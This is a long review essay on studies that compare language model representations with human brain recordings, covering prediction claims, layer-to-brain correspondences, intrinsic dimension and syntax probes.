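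Later work has undermined the inference from early signals to prediction. Take "Sherlock Holmes". Suppose that a feature of "Holmes" correlates at 0.4 with a feature of "Sherlock", which in turn correlates at 0.3 with the brain's response to "Sherlock". If "Holmes" has no other connection with that response, its feature will still correlate with it:

0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

"Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so a regression can use "Holmes" to predict the brain's earlier response to "Sherlock", even if the listener isn't predicting upcoming words.

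Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* by running the analysis on data that cannot contain predictions. They replaced the brain recording first with the vectors of the words being spoken, and then with the sound of the speech. A word's vector predicted the sound before the word better than chance, and more accurately when the word was predictable. Goldstein and colleagues had found both patterns in the brain and interpreted them as signs of prediction. Both patterns appeared in the sound of Sherlock Holmes audiobooks, which three people had heard during ten hours of MEG. The first also appeared in the sound of the podcast from Goldstein and colleagues' study.

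A second MEG dataset came from 27 people who listened to computer-generated speech with carefully controlled acoustics. Predictable words had no advantage in either the sound or the brain data. This would be expected if the regression were picking up regularities in the speech, but each person also heard less than a tenth as many words as in the first dataset, which could have hidden a small effect.

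The earlier controls were too weak. Dropping repeated word pairs did not remove the early signal from the sound. Schönmann and colleagues also tried a stricter method, predicting each word's vector from the previous word's and keeping only the remainder, but the early signal was still there. The remainders no longer predicted earlier word vectors, so the method worked within that set of vectors. But each word can still be identified from its remainder, so the regression can relearn which sounds, or which brain activity, tend to come before that word.

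The sound control shows that the early signal can arise without prediction. A reviewer of an earlier version of the paper pointed out that this doesn't show that all of the signal does. GPT-2's wrong guesses seem harder to explain without prediction, because the speaker never said those words. But GPT-2 computes each guess from the preceding words, so even a wrong guess should share information with them. One could test this by using the wrong guesses to predict the preceding sound.

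Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, tested whether the early activity resembles the activity after the supposedly predicted word begins. They used about ten hours of MEG recordings and the podcast recordings that Goldstein and colleagues had used. They trained a regression on activity about 300 milliseconds after a word began, when the match was strongest, and tested it at other times. If the brain activates a word's representation early, the regression should also work before the word begins. It did, but only in a narrow window just before the word, which could account for at most about 400 milliseconds of the early signal.

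They then removed from the early activity whatever it shared with the later activity. This necessarily eliminated the small overlap, but most of the ordinary early signal remained, so most of that signal is not an early copy of the response that the word later evokes. The test would miss a prediction that the brain stores in a different form from the word itself, so it counts only against the version of the claim in which predicting a word means activating its usual representation ahead of time.

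Claims about longer forecasts face a similar problem. In 2023 Caucheteux and colleagues reported that a regression predicted fMRI responses to stories better when it included the vectors of future words as well as the current word's. Frontal areas seemed to predict further ahead than lower-level areas. But each fMRI scan in that study covered 1.5 seconds, long enough for several words, so the order of events within a scan was lost. When Azizpour and colleagues added future words to their MEG and ECoG regressions, each extra word improved the predictions only after the listener had heard it. Adding past words did help, which means that traces of a word remain in the activity after the next one begins. MEG and ECoG are much better suited than fMRI to questions about timing, but they measure different signals, so this is not an exact replication.

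Better evidence for early activation comes from experiments in which researchers choose the sentences. Azizpour and colleagues describe a study by Wang and colleagues in which EEG patterns just before a highly predictable noun differed depending on whether the noun named something animate. A one-second gap before the noun gave people time to guess it and perhaps encouraged them to do so. The brain can apparently prepare for a word under these conditions, but it is still unclear whether it routinely does so during ordinary listening.

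### Is prediction the reason for the match?

The third claim is about where the brain's representations come from. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) provides its best-known support. Among the 43 models tested, those that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores (r = 0.44, averaged over the three sets of recordings). The researchers also tested the models on a standard collection of other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task they froze the model and trained only a linear classifier on its output. Performance on these tasks did not correlate with brain scores. Next-word prediction was also the only task on which better performance correlated with a better fit to human reading times (r = 0.67).

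The correlation among language models disappeared when Hadidi and colleagues used contiguous splits, but it does appear in other datasets. The argument that it means brains and language models share the goal of prediction therefore has to be addressed separately.

*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) suggests that next-word prediction is a convenient way to discover useful features of language, and that the brain may have acquired similar features by other means. To predict the next word well, a network has to pick up parts of speech, topics, who a pronoun refers to and much else. These features would help with almost any language task, including whatever the brain is doing.

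They tested the idea on 97 representations: word vectors, layers of language models such as GPT-2 and BERT, layers of translation models, and the internal features of programs that label names or parts of speech. Five people had listened to about five hours of stories in an fMRI scanner, and each representation got a brain score. Each also got a score for generality, meaning how well it transfers to all the others. The calculation has four steps:

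1. Start with the GloVe vectors of some text and train a small network to squeeze them into 20 numbers that are as useful as possible for reconstructing representation A.
2. Train a decoder to reconstruct another representation, C, from the same 20 numbers.
3. Do the same with B in place of A, and count how often each gives the smaller error for C. If A wins on 75% of the test samples, it gets 0.75 / 0.25 = 3.
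4. Average these ratios over all opponents and all targets.

The limit of 20 numbers stops a representation from winning merely because it has more dimensions.

Brain scores correlated with next-word prediction at r = 0.847 and with generality at r = 0.864. The difference is not significant, so we cannot tell from these data which of them matters. Antonello and Huth then tested a deliberately implausible alternative, the ability to transfer to a model that translates English into German. It correlated with brain scores at r = 0.780, although none of the listeners spoke fluent German. Inferring from the next-word correlation that the brain predicts upcoming words is like inferring from this one that the brain processes English in order to translate it into German.

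The generality score depends on which 97 representations are in the set, and a set with many layers from language models will favour representations that resemble those layers. Generality is therefore not an independent alternative to prediction as an explanation. But Antonello and Huth need to show only that the correlation fits more than one explanation, and the translation result is enough to show that.

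Their second analysis compares layers within one model. GPT-2's last layers are the best at predicting the next word, but brain scores peaked 60 to 80% of the way through the network and then fell. In the smaller GPT-2, which has 12 layers, the last layer explained no variance anywhere in the cortex that the ninth didn't already explain. If some brain area represented a prediction of the next word the way GPT-2's last layer does, the last layer should have explained additional variance there.

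This is good evidence that no brain area resembles the model's output, at least at the resolution of fMRI. It is weaker evidence about whether prediction is the goal of learning, because prediction could shape a network's middle layers, or a person's language areas, without those parts containing an explicit guess. Antonello and Huth accept this possibility but object that it makes predictive coding very hard to test. They regard their results as a reason to stop citing brain scores in support of the theory, not as evidence against it. Merlin and Toneva's earlier comparison of normal and scrambled text gives a similar reason for caution, since next-word prediction could not fully explain the match between model and brain.

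Even if people and models both predict words, they may do it in different ways. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) describes networks that learned to predict simulated orbits very accurately but failed on related physics problems, which suggests that they had not learned the law of gravity that generated the orbits. Similarly, GPT-2 and Goldstein's volunteers made closely matching guesses from the same text, but this agreement in output doesn't show that they arrived at their guesses in the same way.

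### Brain scores during training and in larger models

If better prediction made a model more brain-like, its brain score should keep rising as long as its predictions improve. AlKhamissi and colleagues could follow this within single models, because the developers of Pythia saved copies throughout training. The eight models have between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and all trained on about 300 billion tokens. The curves had much the same shape at every size:

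| Tokens seen in training | Brain score |
|---|---|
| up to about 128 million | close to that of the untrained model |
| 128 million to 8 billion | rises steeply, with a peak between 2 and 8 billion |
| 8 to 300 billion | level or slightly falling |

Most of the training thus took place after the brain score had stopped rising. Up to about 2 billion tokens, the score closely followed the models' success at next-word prediction. The relationship then faded, probably in part because two quantities that barely change will not correlate strongly. But the models were still getting better at reasoning and world knowledge, while their grasp of grammar levelled off at around 4 billion tokens, about when the brain score did. This fits the feature-discovery account, in which learning to predict raises the brain score while it teaches the model features that the brain's language areas also use, and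 further improvement in prediction comes from other things.

For larger models, the evidence is mixed. The eLife study *Scale matters* compared ECoG recordings of people listening to a 30-minute story with models of 82 million to 70 billion parameters. Each tenfold increase in model size raised brain scores by about the same amount. The researchers saw a plateau above 13 billion parameters, but one reviewer thought the same curve looked like a decline. The match was best at the same time relative to the start of a word, regardless of model size.

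AlKhamissi and colleagues, by contrast, found that size did not reliably predict brain scores when every model contributed the same number of features. They used 128 units from each model, chosen because they responded more to sentences than to a control such as strings of nonwords. The longer vectors of larger models could therefore explain some of the rise in the ECoG study. That study reported the same trend after compressing the vectors, but the reviewer noted that compression seemed to hurt the larger models more. The two studies also differ in their recordings and range of model sizes, so the number of features may not fully explain their different results.

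In the ECoG study, the layer that best matched brain activity came proportionally earlier in larger models. The researchers explain this with an idea from interpretability research, that a language model works in two phases. The early and middle layers build an abstract description of the text, and the later layers use it to predict the next word. Larger models seem to complete the first phase in about the same number of layers as smaller ones, which leaves more layers for the second. The brain match is best around the end of the first phase. This agrees with what Antonello and Huth found in GPT-2, although brain recordings alone can't confirm that the match declines in later layers because those layers specialise in prediction.

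A more direct test of the third claim would be to train the same network on the same text with different goals and compare the resulting brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues considered this in 2021 and judged it too expensive to do for many models and tasks. Another problem they saw was that engineers settled on today's network designs partly because those designs predict text well, so prediction might have shaped even a network that was never trained on it.

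## Does the order of a model's layers match the order of processing in the brain?

Interpretability researchers often describe a language model as working in stages: early layers represent the form of the words, middle layers represent their meaning most fully, and late layers predict the next word. Much of the evidence comes from probes. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) trained probes on the layers of six text models. The probes recovered surface properties such as sentence length less well in deeper layers, and recovered properties related to meaning best around the middle. They also trained a linear map for each layer to predict the next word from its vectors. These predictions improved steadily with depth and were always best in the last layer.

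The stages overlap because the residual stream keeps most of what earlier layers added. A layer's role may also change with the input or the length of the context, according to research cited in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025).

Researchers have used brain recordings to test two claims about these layers:

- Middle layers predict brain activity best.
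- Successive layers match successive moments or regions in the brain.

A model's middle layers could predict brain activity best overall even if the order of its layers didn't match the order of processing in the brain. For example, the middle layers might predict every region best at every moment.

### The middle-layer peak

The peak in brain alignment at intermediate layers is one of the most consistent findings in this field. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2026), in *Brain–Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies published between 2023 and 2025 and concluded that they support an advantage for these layers. ECoG recordings analysed by Goldstein and colleagues also show it. The best layer of GPT2-XL for the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, was layer 22 of 48.

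The advantage of intermediate layers also extends beyond English. In *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?*, Lei, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared 14 models with fMRI from Mandarin speakers who listened to *The Little Prince*. They estimated one brain response per sentence in 12 language regions, and in most cases an intermediate layer predicted it best. They also report that models with better sentence comprehension predicted brain responses better (r = 0.60), but their comprehension test is doubtful. A model had to place a Chinese sentence closer to its correct English translation than to four altered versions. The best model succeeded about 31% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and several models scored below 20%.

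Leakage between training and test sentences probably didn't cause the middle-layer peak, because in the Pereira data leakage moved the best scores away from GPT2-XL's middle layers.

The best-matching layer is only loosely in the "middle", though. In the six text models that Cheng and colleagues tested, it was 40 to 70% of the way through. In the smallest GPT-Neo model it was about three-quarters of the way through, and in the largest it was in the first quarter for most electrodes. In all of these models, the best match came some way before the output.

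### Intrinsic dimension

Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, suggest that the peak occurs because a layer predicts the brain well when it represents many abstract features of the text at once. They measured this with intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions, possibly curved, in which a layer's activations vary. A rolled-up sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is two because two coordinates can locate any point on it. Likewise, a layer may use thousands of numbers per token while its activations lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions.

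One can estimate the dimension from distances between neighbouring points. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows in proportion to rᵈ. To take in twice as many neighbours, the radius therefore has to grow by a factor of about 2 to the power 1/d:

r₂ₖ / rₖ ≈ 2^(1/d), so d ≈ ln 2 / ln(r₂ₖ / rₖ),

where rₖ is the distance to the kth nearest neighbour. If the 20th neighbour is typically 1.41 times as far away as the 10th, the dimension is about 2. If it is only 1.07 times as far away, the dimension is about 10. The choice of k matters. With a very small k the estimate picks up local noise, and with a very large k the curvature of the surface distorts it.

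Cheng and Antonello used fMRI from three people who had each listened to 20 hours of podcast stories. They measured the dimension of every layer in four models on 10,000 random passages from a large text collection rather than on the stories, so the measure describes the layer's general behaviour. Across the layers of each model, dimension and brain score, averaged over voxels, correlated at between 0.85 and 0.96. In OPT-1.3B, the brain score peaked at layer 17, where the layer-by-layer predictions of the next word began to improve sharply. Cheng and Antonello interpret this as the point where the model switches from describing the text to predicting the next word. The change was more gradual in Pythia-6.9B, but its dimension and brain score rose together during training, and both ended up peaking at layer 13.

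The 2026 follow-up by Cheng and colleagues covered nine models, including three trained on speech. It added ECoG data and compared dimension with the rival explanation, surprisal. The table gives some of the rank correlations across layers for fMRI. A negative number in the last column means that layers with better next-token predictions tended to have higher brain scores.

| Model | Dimension and brain score | Surprisal and brain score |
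|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 0.82 | −0.82 |
| OPT-13B | 0.85 | −0.83 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.94 | −0.27 |
| WavLM base-plus (speech) | −0.14 | 0.85 |
| Whisper large (speech) | 0.97 | −0.98 |

In the two larger OPT models and Whisper, surprisal does as well as dimension. Across the text models combined, dimension does better, with 0.88 against −0.63 for fMRI and 0.83 against −0.31 for ECoG. Surprisal does worse mainly because of the late layers, where next-word prediction keeps improving while the brain score falls. The layer with the highest dimension was usually the layer with the best brain score or next to it, and was never more than five layers away. When Cheng and colleagues put both measures into one regression, surprisal explained nothing beyond what dimension explained in fMRI, and had about a quarter of dimension's effect in ECoG.

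A high dimension alone does not make features good at predicting brain activity. Cheng and colleagues gave each word a random vector and expanded these vectors into random features of increasing dimension. The fMRI score levelled off at about 0.04, even with a dimension above 150, while the best layers of the trained models scored above 0.1 with a lower dimension. The researchers conclude that a high dimension is a symptom of having learned rich features of language, some of which help to predict brain activity.

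They also fine-tuned layer 9 of WavLM base-plus to predict fMRI responses, which increased both the layer's dimension and the amount of meaning that probes could read from it. This shows that improving a layer's fit to the brain can enrich its meaning, at least in this model, but not that adding meaning to a layer raises its brain score. WavLM base-plus was a favourable case because its original match to the brain depended mostly on sound, which left a lot of meaning to gain. Dimension also counts features without identifying them, which is one reason researchers have tried to explain the peak with sparse autoencoders as well.

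### Layers and moments in time

Goldstein and colleagues used the podcast recordings from their 2022 study of prediction to test whether the order of a model's layers matches the order of processing in the brain. They ran the same kind of regression for every layer of GPT2-XL at each of 161 lags, from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after. They then found the lag at which each layer predicted best and correlated it with the layer's number. The table shows the results for words that GPT2-XL had predicted correctly.

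| Area | Electrodes | Correlation of layer number and best lag |
|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near the auditory cortex | 28 | no clear order |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.85 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 |

In the temporal pole, layer 1 best matched brain activity about 100 milliseconds before the word began, and layer 48 about 400 milliseconds after it began. Llama 2 produced a similar pattern.

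The correlations exaggerate the strength of the evidence because the 48 layers are not independent measurements. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so they will tend to peak at similar times. A statistical model that allowed for differences between electrodes and between patients gives more convincing evidence that deeper layers peaked later.

The order could also have a simpler cause. From the first layer to the last, GPT2-XL's vector shifts from representing the current word towards representing the predicted next word. The patient hears these two words in the same order, so later layers might peak later even if the brain does nothing like the model's sequence of steps. To test this, Goldstein and colleagues created artificial layers by blending the first and last layers in gradually changing proportions. The real layers showed a stronger order than the blends, which rules out an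 even shift between the words as the cause, but not an uneven one. The order also appeared for words that GPT2-XL had failed to predict. This is harder to explain by a shift between the words, because the last layer then represents a word that the patient never hears.

They also compared GPT2-XL with hand-built features for speech sounds, word parts, grammar and meaning. These features predicted brain activity less accurately than GPT2-XL did and showed no matching order in time. But this is only one way of turning linguistic theory into numbers. They also compressed each set of features to 50 dimensions, which may have removed a lot of information from the word-part code, which had more than 6,000 entries per word.

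MEG data show a similar order for many more models. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, used ten hours of recordings from each of three people listening to audiobooks. They reversed the regression, predicting the vectors of nine layers in each model from the brain signal at a given moment. Averaged over nine recent or widely used models, a layer's depth correlated at 0.99 with the time of its best match. This correlation is based on nine averaged points, and it measures how regular the order is, not how far apart the peaks are. The untrained versions of the models showed no such order.

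Raugel and colleagues also did not find a clear order in every model or condition. In the Pythia family, the correlation was 0.44 (not significant) for the smallest model and 0.96 for the largest. Llama 3.2 3B showed no significant order when given each word without context (0.19), but a clear one with 1,000 words of context (0.93). Most of that increase came within the first 50 words. BERT and RoBERTa, which use the text on both sides of a word, matched the brain about as well overall as the other models, but their layers followed the brain's order much less closely.

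### Layers and regions

If brain areas farther from the ear do more abstract processing, deeper layers should match areas farther along the route. Mischler, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this with electrodes inside the skulls of eight patients and 12 models of about seven billion parameters. They grouped the electrodes by distance from the primary auditory cortex and calculated the average layer that each group matched, weighted by brain score:

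average layer = Σ l × s(l) / Σ s(l),

where s(l) is the rescaled score of layer l. If layers 10, 20 and 30 have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is layer 21. This average generally increased with distance from the auditory cortex. The increase was more regular in models that did better on tests of comprehension and reasoning (r = 0.79), but this link between performance and order was significant only when the models had at least 50 tokens of context.

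Nastase (2024), in *Open reviews*, a collection of signed peer reviews, raises doubts about this method. Straight-line distance is a crude measure of processing depth. For example, the posterior temporal and inferior frontal areas are far apart, but a thick bundle of fibres connects them. Averaging electrodes into groups removes some of their variability and so probably inflates the correlation. Nastase, who also worked on the Goldstein study, adds that Mischler and colleagues used only a 100-millisecond window around the middle of each word, although higher-level processing should also happen later. Mischler and colleagues got the same result when they ordered the electrodes by response speed instead of distance, which answers part of the criticism.

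The match also depends on model size. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the eLife study of model size, compared four GPT-Neo models on the podcast recordings. In the smallest model, the best layers were earlier for electrodes in the superior temporal gyrus than for those in the inferior frontal gyrus. In the largest, with 20 billion parameters, this order mostly disappeared. It returned when the analysis included only electrodes whose best layer was in the first half of the model. Among these electrodes, the average best layer ranged from 22% of the model's depth in the middle superior temporal gyrus to 37% in one part of Broca's area. However, the best layers within each area had a standard deviation of 11 to 18 percentage points, so the areas overlapped a great deal.

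Larger models therefore showed a clearer order in time in the MEG study but a less clear order across brain regions in this one. If a large model finishes building its description of the text in its first few layers, those layers will best predict activity in most regions, regardless of where those regions are in the brain. The two studies also used different models and recordings, which could explain the different results.

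### Three languages and no consistent order

The strongest evidence against an order across brain regions comes from *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, by Yang, He and colleagues. They used fMRI data from 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers who each heard *The Little Prince* in their own language. They divided the brain into 416 parcels and averaged the signal within each. They fitted a regression using features from multilingual BERT, a 12-layer model trained on many languages, and always tested it on a whole scanning run left out of the fitting.

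Most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in score in most parcels, and the brain networks with the highest scores at one layer generally had the highest scores at the others. When Yang and colleagues mapped the best layer for every parcel, early layers scored highest in part of the temporal lobe for Mandarin, in frontal areas for English and in visual areas for French. The layers' vectors were far from identical, and they became less similar the further apart the layers were. In English, GPT-2's scores also differed little between layers. The larger Mistral model showed bigger differences in a few places, but neither model showed a simple progression from sensory areas to higher ones.

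When the researchers repeatedly resampled the participants within each language, they got the same best layer in about 90% of parcels, so it is unlikely that a few unusual listeners produced the maps. But everyone in a language group heard the same narrator read the same translation, and quirks of that recording could also make a layer consistently best in one language but not in another.

Context made little difference to the overall scores. FastText, a set of static word vectors, predicted brain activity at least as well as multilingual BERT's last layer in all three languages. A comparison within the English model gave more support to context, because layer 12 explained variance in 46 parcels that the model's context-free input vectors did not, while the input vectors explained no significant extra variance in any parcel. These parcels did not clearly coincide with areas known to integrate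 context.

Even here, the middle layers had the highest average scores. Surprisal could not explain this, because it fell steadily through to the last layer. Intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 10, which was also too late to match the peak in scores.

### How far the results conflict

| Study | Recording | Main models | Order found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues (2025) | ECoG | GPT2-XL, Llama 2 | in time, in three of four areas |
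| Raugel and colleagues | MEG | 22 models, mostly left-to-right | in time, weak in BERT |
| Mischler and colleagues | electrodes inside the skull | 12 left-to-right models | across regions |
| Hong and colleagues | ECoG | four GPT-Neo models | across regions, clearest in small models |
| Yang and colleagues | fMRI | multilingual BERT | none shared by the three languages |

The fMRI study doesn't contradict the findings about timing. Its scanner took one image every two seconds, and the slow blood response blurs the signal further, so a shift of half a second between early and late layers would be almost impossible to see. An order was also less likely to appear because Yang and colleagues used a BERT model and gave it only the current sentence, about 15 words on average. Raugel and colleagues found that the order was weak in BERT models and dependent on context, even with millisecond recordings.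 The result for GPT-2 suggests that BERT's design isn't the whole explanation, but GPT-2 is also an old and fairly small model.

The studies disagree about regions, but less than they seem to. Mischler and colleagues measured a gradual shift in the average layer, whereas Yang and colleagues mostly tested pairs of layers or picked the single best one. If 12 layers have nearly equal scores, there can be a gentle trend even when no two layers differ significantly. The fMRI scores were also low, at most about 0.04 when averaged over a brain network, so any differences between layers were tiny. Averaging the voxels in a parcel can also hide local differences in which layer matches best. Higher brain areas could therefore still have a mild tendency to match deeper layers better, but the evidence from the three languages and from the largest GPT-Neo model does not fit a fixed correspondence in which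 each layer has its own region.

The studies agree on the middle-layer peak, and Lei and colleagues also found it when they analysed the same Mandarin recordings with much larger models. The studies also agree that surprisal does not explain the peak. They disagree about whether intrinsic dimension does, but they measured it differently. Yang and colleagues used words from the story and only each point's two nearest neighbours, the setting most exposed to local noise. Cheng and colleagues used general text and a wider range of neighbours. But the explanation was not completely reliable in their own fMRI data either. It worked well for OPT-125M (0.90) but not for Pythia-160M (0.33), though both models have 12 layers.

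Yang and colleagues suggest that brain scores depend largely on word information that the model preserves from layer to layer. This would explain why their maps barely change with depth and why static vectors score so well. If they are right, a layer's full vector is a poor tool for testing the stages that interpretability researchers describe. A more precise test would use only what each layer adds, such as the outputs of its attention heads.

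## Do the grammatical representations found in models appear in the brain?

A layer's full vector mixes grammar with word meaning, position and other information, so researchers have to isolate the grammar before they can look for it in the brain. Interpretability researchers have done this by recovering a sentence's whole parse tree from the distances between word vectors, and by finding single units that track singular and plural.

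### Trees and number units in models

A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The old dog barked", "The" and "old" depend on "dog", and "dog" depends on "barked". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in the vectors of BERT and of ELMo, an older recurrent model. Their structural probe is a single matrix B, the same for every sentence, that gives a predicted distance

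d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²,

where hᵢ is the vector of word i. Training adjusts B until these squared lengths come as close as possible to the distances in sentences that linguists have already parsed.

Suppose B places "dog" at (0, 0, 0), "The" at (1, 0, 0), "old" at (0, 1, 0) and "barked" at (0, 0, 1).

| Pair | Distance in the sentence | Distance in the tree | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The, old | 1 | 2 | 2 |
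| The, dog | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The, barked | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| old, dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| old, barked | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| dog, barked | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The squared lengths match distances in the tree rather than word order. Squaring works because each link has its own direction, at right angles to the others, so the squared lengths along a path add up. Prim's algorithm recovers the tree by starting from any word and repeatedly adding the shortest link to an unconnected word. A similar probe estimates a word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its transformed vector. "Barked" has depth 0, "dog" has depth 1, and "The" and "old" have depth 2. Hewitt and Manning found such transformations for BERT and ELMo but not for simpler baselines.

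Distances between words alone can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", so Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, trained a "polar probe" that also uses the direction from one word to another. The probe was trained to find a transformation in which all links between a verb and its subject point the same way, at right angles to the links between a verb and its object. It distinguished types of link with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for the structural probe and 0.50 (chance) for a polar probe trained on a model with random weights. The raw vectors scored 0.80 without any probe, probably because nouns, verbs and other parts of speech already form clusters.

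Structural probes may rely partly on shortcuts. For example, neighbouring words are often grammatically linked, so a probe could do fairly well by tracking how far apart words are in the sentence. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it is unclear whether these probes detect abstract syntax or such surface cues.

The number units come from a recurrent network, a design that reads text one word at a time. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) reported that two of the network's 1,300 units carried most of the information about whether a distant subject was singular or plural. In "The keys to the cabinet are", such a unit has to retain the information that "keys" is plural until the verb, despite the singular "cabinet" in between. The evidence is causal because removing either unit led the network to make many more agreement errors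 over long distances.

### Parse trees in brain recordings

*Finding structure during incremental speech comprehension* reports the most detailed test of the structural probe against brain data. Sixteen people listened to sentences such as "The dog found in the park was covered in mud" while the researchers recorded EEG and MEG together. After hearing "The dog found", a listener can't yet tell whether the dog found something (the active reading) or somebody found the dog (the passive reading). The word "was" shows that the passive reading is correct. "Found" has depth 0 in the tree for the active reading and depth 2 in the tree for the passive reading.

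The researchers gave BERT each sentence one word at a time and used the probe to estimate the depth of every word so far. These estimates changed as the sentence went on and roughly followed the way other volunteers completed the same fragments. The researchers then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to test whether sentences with similar depths produced similar brain activity.

The models' grammatical representations matched brain activity at the first verb, the preposition and the main verb. The match began in the frontal and temporal lobes on both sides, but by the later words it was only on the left. At the first verb, brain activity matched the sentences' distance from the active reading. By the preposition, it matched their distance from the passive reading, and this match was marginal at the main verb (p = 0.06). Simpler measures, such as how often a verb takes an object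 in large text collections, did not significantly match brain activity.

This check is more specific than most because it reduces BERT's vectors to a few numbers with a known meaning. But the numbers do not measure grammar alone. BERT gives different depths to "found" and "walked" in sentences with the same structure, since its estimate also depends on how the verb is normally used and on whether a dog is likely to be doing the action. The researchers wanted this mixture because they think listeners combine the same clues. They also note that the earliest effects could reflect the different nouns in the sentences. Attributing the match to the tree in particular would require showing that an equally small set of non-grammatical features from BERT matches the brain less well.

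Orhan, Dehaene and Cohen (2026), in *Tree-like neural codes for syntax in the human brain*, looked for syntax trees in signals recorded from electrodes inside patients' skulls while the patients listened to sentences. They measured how much of the signal they could explain with small vector spaces that encode a tree. They report that these spaces explained variance that nothing else in their analysis did, in areas that included the inferior frontal and superior temporal gyri. Dependency trees appeared late, 0.7 to 1.5 seconds after the end of a word. Together with some simpler word features, the tree spaces also accounted for most of the brain signal that a neural network's activations could predict. If this holds up, it would be the best evidence so far that a model predicts brain activity because both encode trees.

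So far the work has appeared only in conference abstracts, which do not give the number of patients or the size of the effects. The abstracts also differ on constituent trees, which group words into nested phrases. The October 2026 abstract reports effects for both dependency trees and constituent trees, while another abstract with the same title reports an effect for dependency trees but none for constituent trees. In the October abstract, the signal for constituent trees falls in the second before the word ends. Such early signals need the control that Schönmann and colleagues applied to word prediction, because neighbouring words share grammatical information as well as meaning.

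Diego-Simón and colleagues tested their polar probe only on language models, so the brain evidence covers distances and depths in a syntax tree but not the directions that distinguish a subject from an object.

### Sentence rhythms

*Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (An, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied the same probe to models and brains. The probe builds on a 2016 experiment in which people heard four syllables per second. Every two syllables formed a phrase and every four formed a sentence, so phrases came at 2 Hz and sentences at 1 Hz. The sound itself had no rhythm at those rates, so if brain activity rises and falls once per second, the listener must be grouping the syllables somehow.

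An and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 26 native Chinese speakers who heard such sequences. They gave similar text to six language models and treated each feed-forward neuron's activations as a signal with four values per second. All six models had neurons whose signals peaked at 1 or 2 Hz. The models handled phrases and sentences in similar layers, whereas the brain used partly different regions for the two. Measured with RSA, the models resembled the left hemisphere more than the right. Newer models were not consistently closer to the brain. Gemma 2 resembled it more than Gemma did, but Llama 3.1 resembled it less than Llama 2 did.

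A peak at the sentence rate does not have to come from a representation of the sentence. Suppose that every sentence has the order adjective, noun, verb, noun. A neuron that responds only to verbs will have the activations

0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, …

and therefore a peak at 1 Hz. One that responds only to nouns will be active on every second word and have a peak at 2 Hz. An and colleagues knew of this problem and added a control in which they shuffled the words so that no part of speech kept returning to the same place. But the shuffling destroys the sentences along with the regular pattern of verbs and nouns. Neurons that pass this control may track either one, and so may the matching brain sites.

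### Taking grammar out of the model

Several groups have instead estimated how much of a model's brain score depends on grammar, mostly with fMRI.

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021) isolated GPT-2's grammatical information by averaging its representations over sentences with the same structure but different words, as Feghhi and colleagues later did for their baseline. In brain recordings from 345 people, grammar and meaning mapped onto the same widely distributed regions rather than separate areas. An and colleagues, who review this work, write that word meanings and how they combine often explain much of the match between models and brains, more than syntax alone does.

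Reddy and Wehbe (2021) derived grammatical features from parse trees, not from a model's activations. Earlier fMRI studies had mostly used a single number for how hard a sentence is to parse. When Reddy and Wehbe controlled for this difficulty, their features still explained additional activity in parts of the language system. Again, they could not distinguish these regions from those that process meaning. The survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023) describes a similar result for parts of speech and dependencies, which are spread across brain networks rather than concentrated in one region.

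Oota and colleagues (2023) removed single properties from BERT's vectors. For a property z, such as the depth of a sentence's tree, the method amounts to

h′ = h − (the part of h that a linear regression can predict from z),

followed by a new brain regression with h′ in place of h. The brain score dropped for every property they removed. Two grammatical ones, tree depth and the sequence of main phrases in the sentence, had the largest influence on how the score varied from layer to layer. That shows that these properties, or something correlated with them, contribute to the match. Longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, however, so removing depth also removes some information about length. The unspecific drops in Jia's later removal experiments are another reason for caution.

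A linear removal can also leave traces that a more complicated readout could recover. Pasquiou and colleagues (2023) avoided this by training versions of GloVe and GPT-2 on text from which they had removed either the grammatical or the semantic information. They then used the models to predict fMRI recordings of people listening to a story. Most language regions were sensitive to both kinds of information, in varying proportions. The areas best predicted by each kind were more clearly separate in the left hemisphere than in the right. Word meaning cannot explain the brain score of a model trained without it, so this is the cleanest fMRI evidence that grammatical information by itself matches brain activity to some degree.

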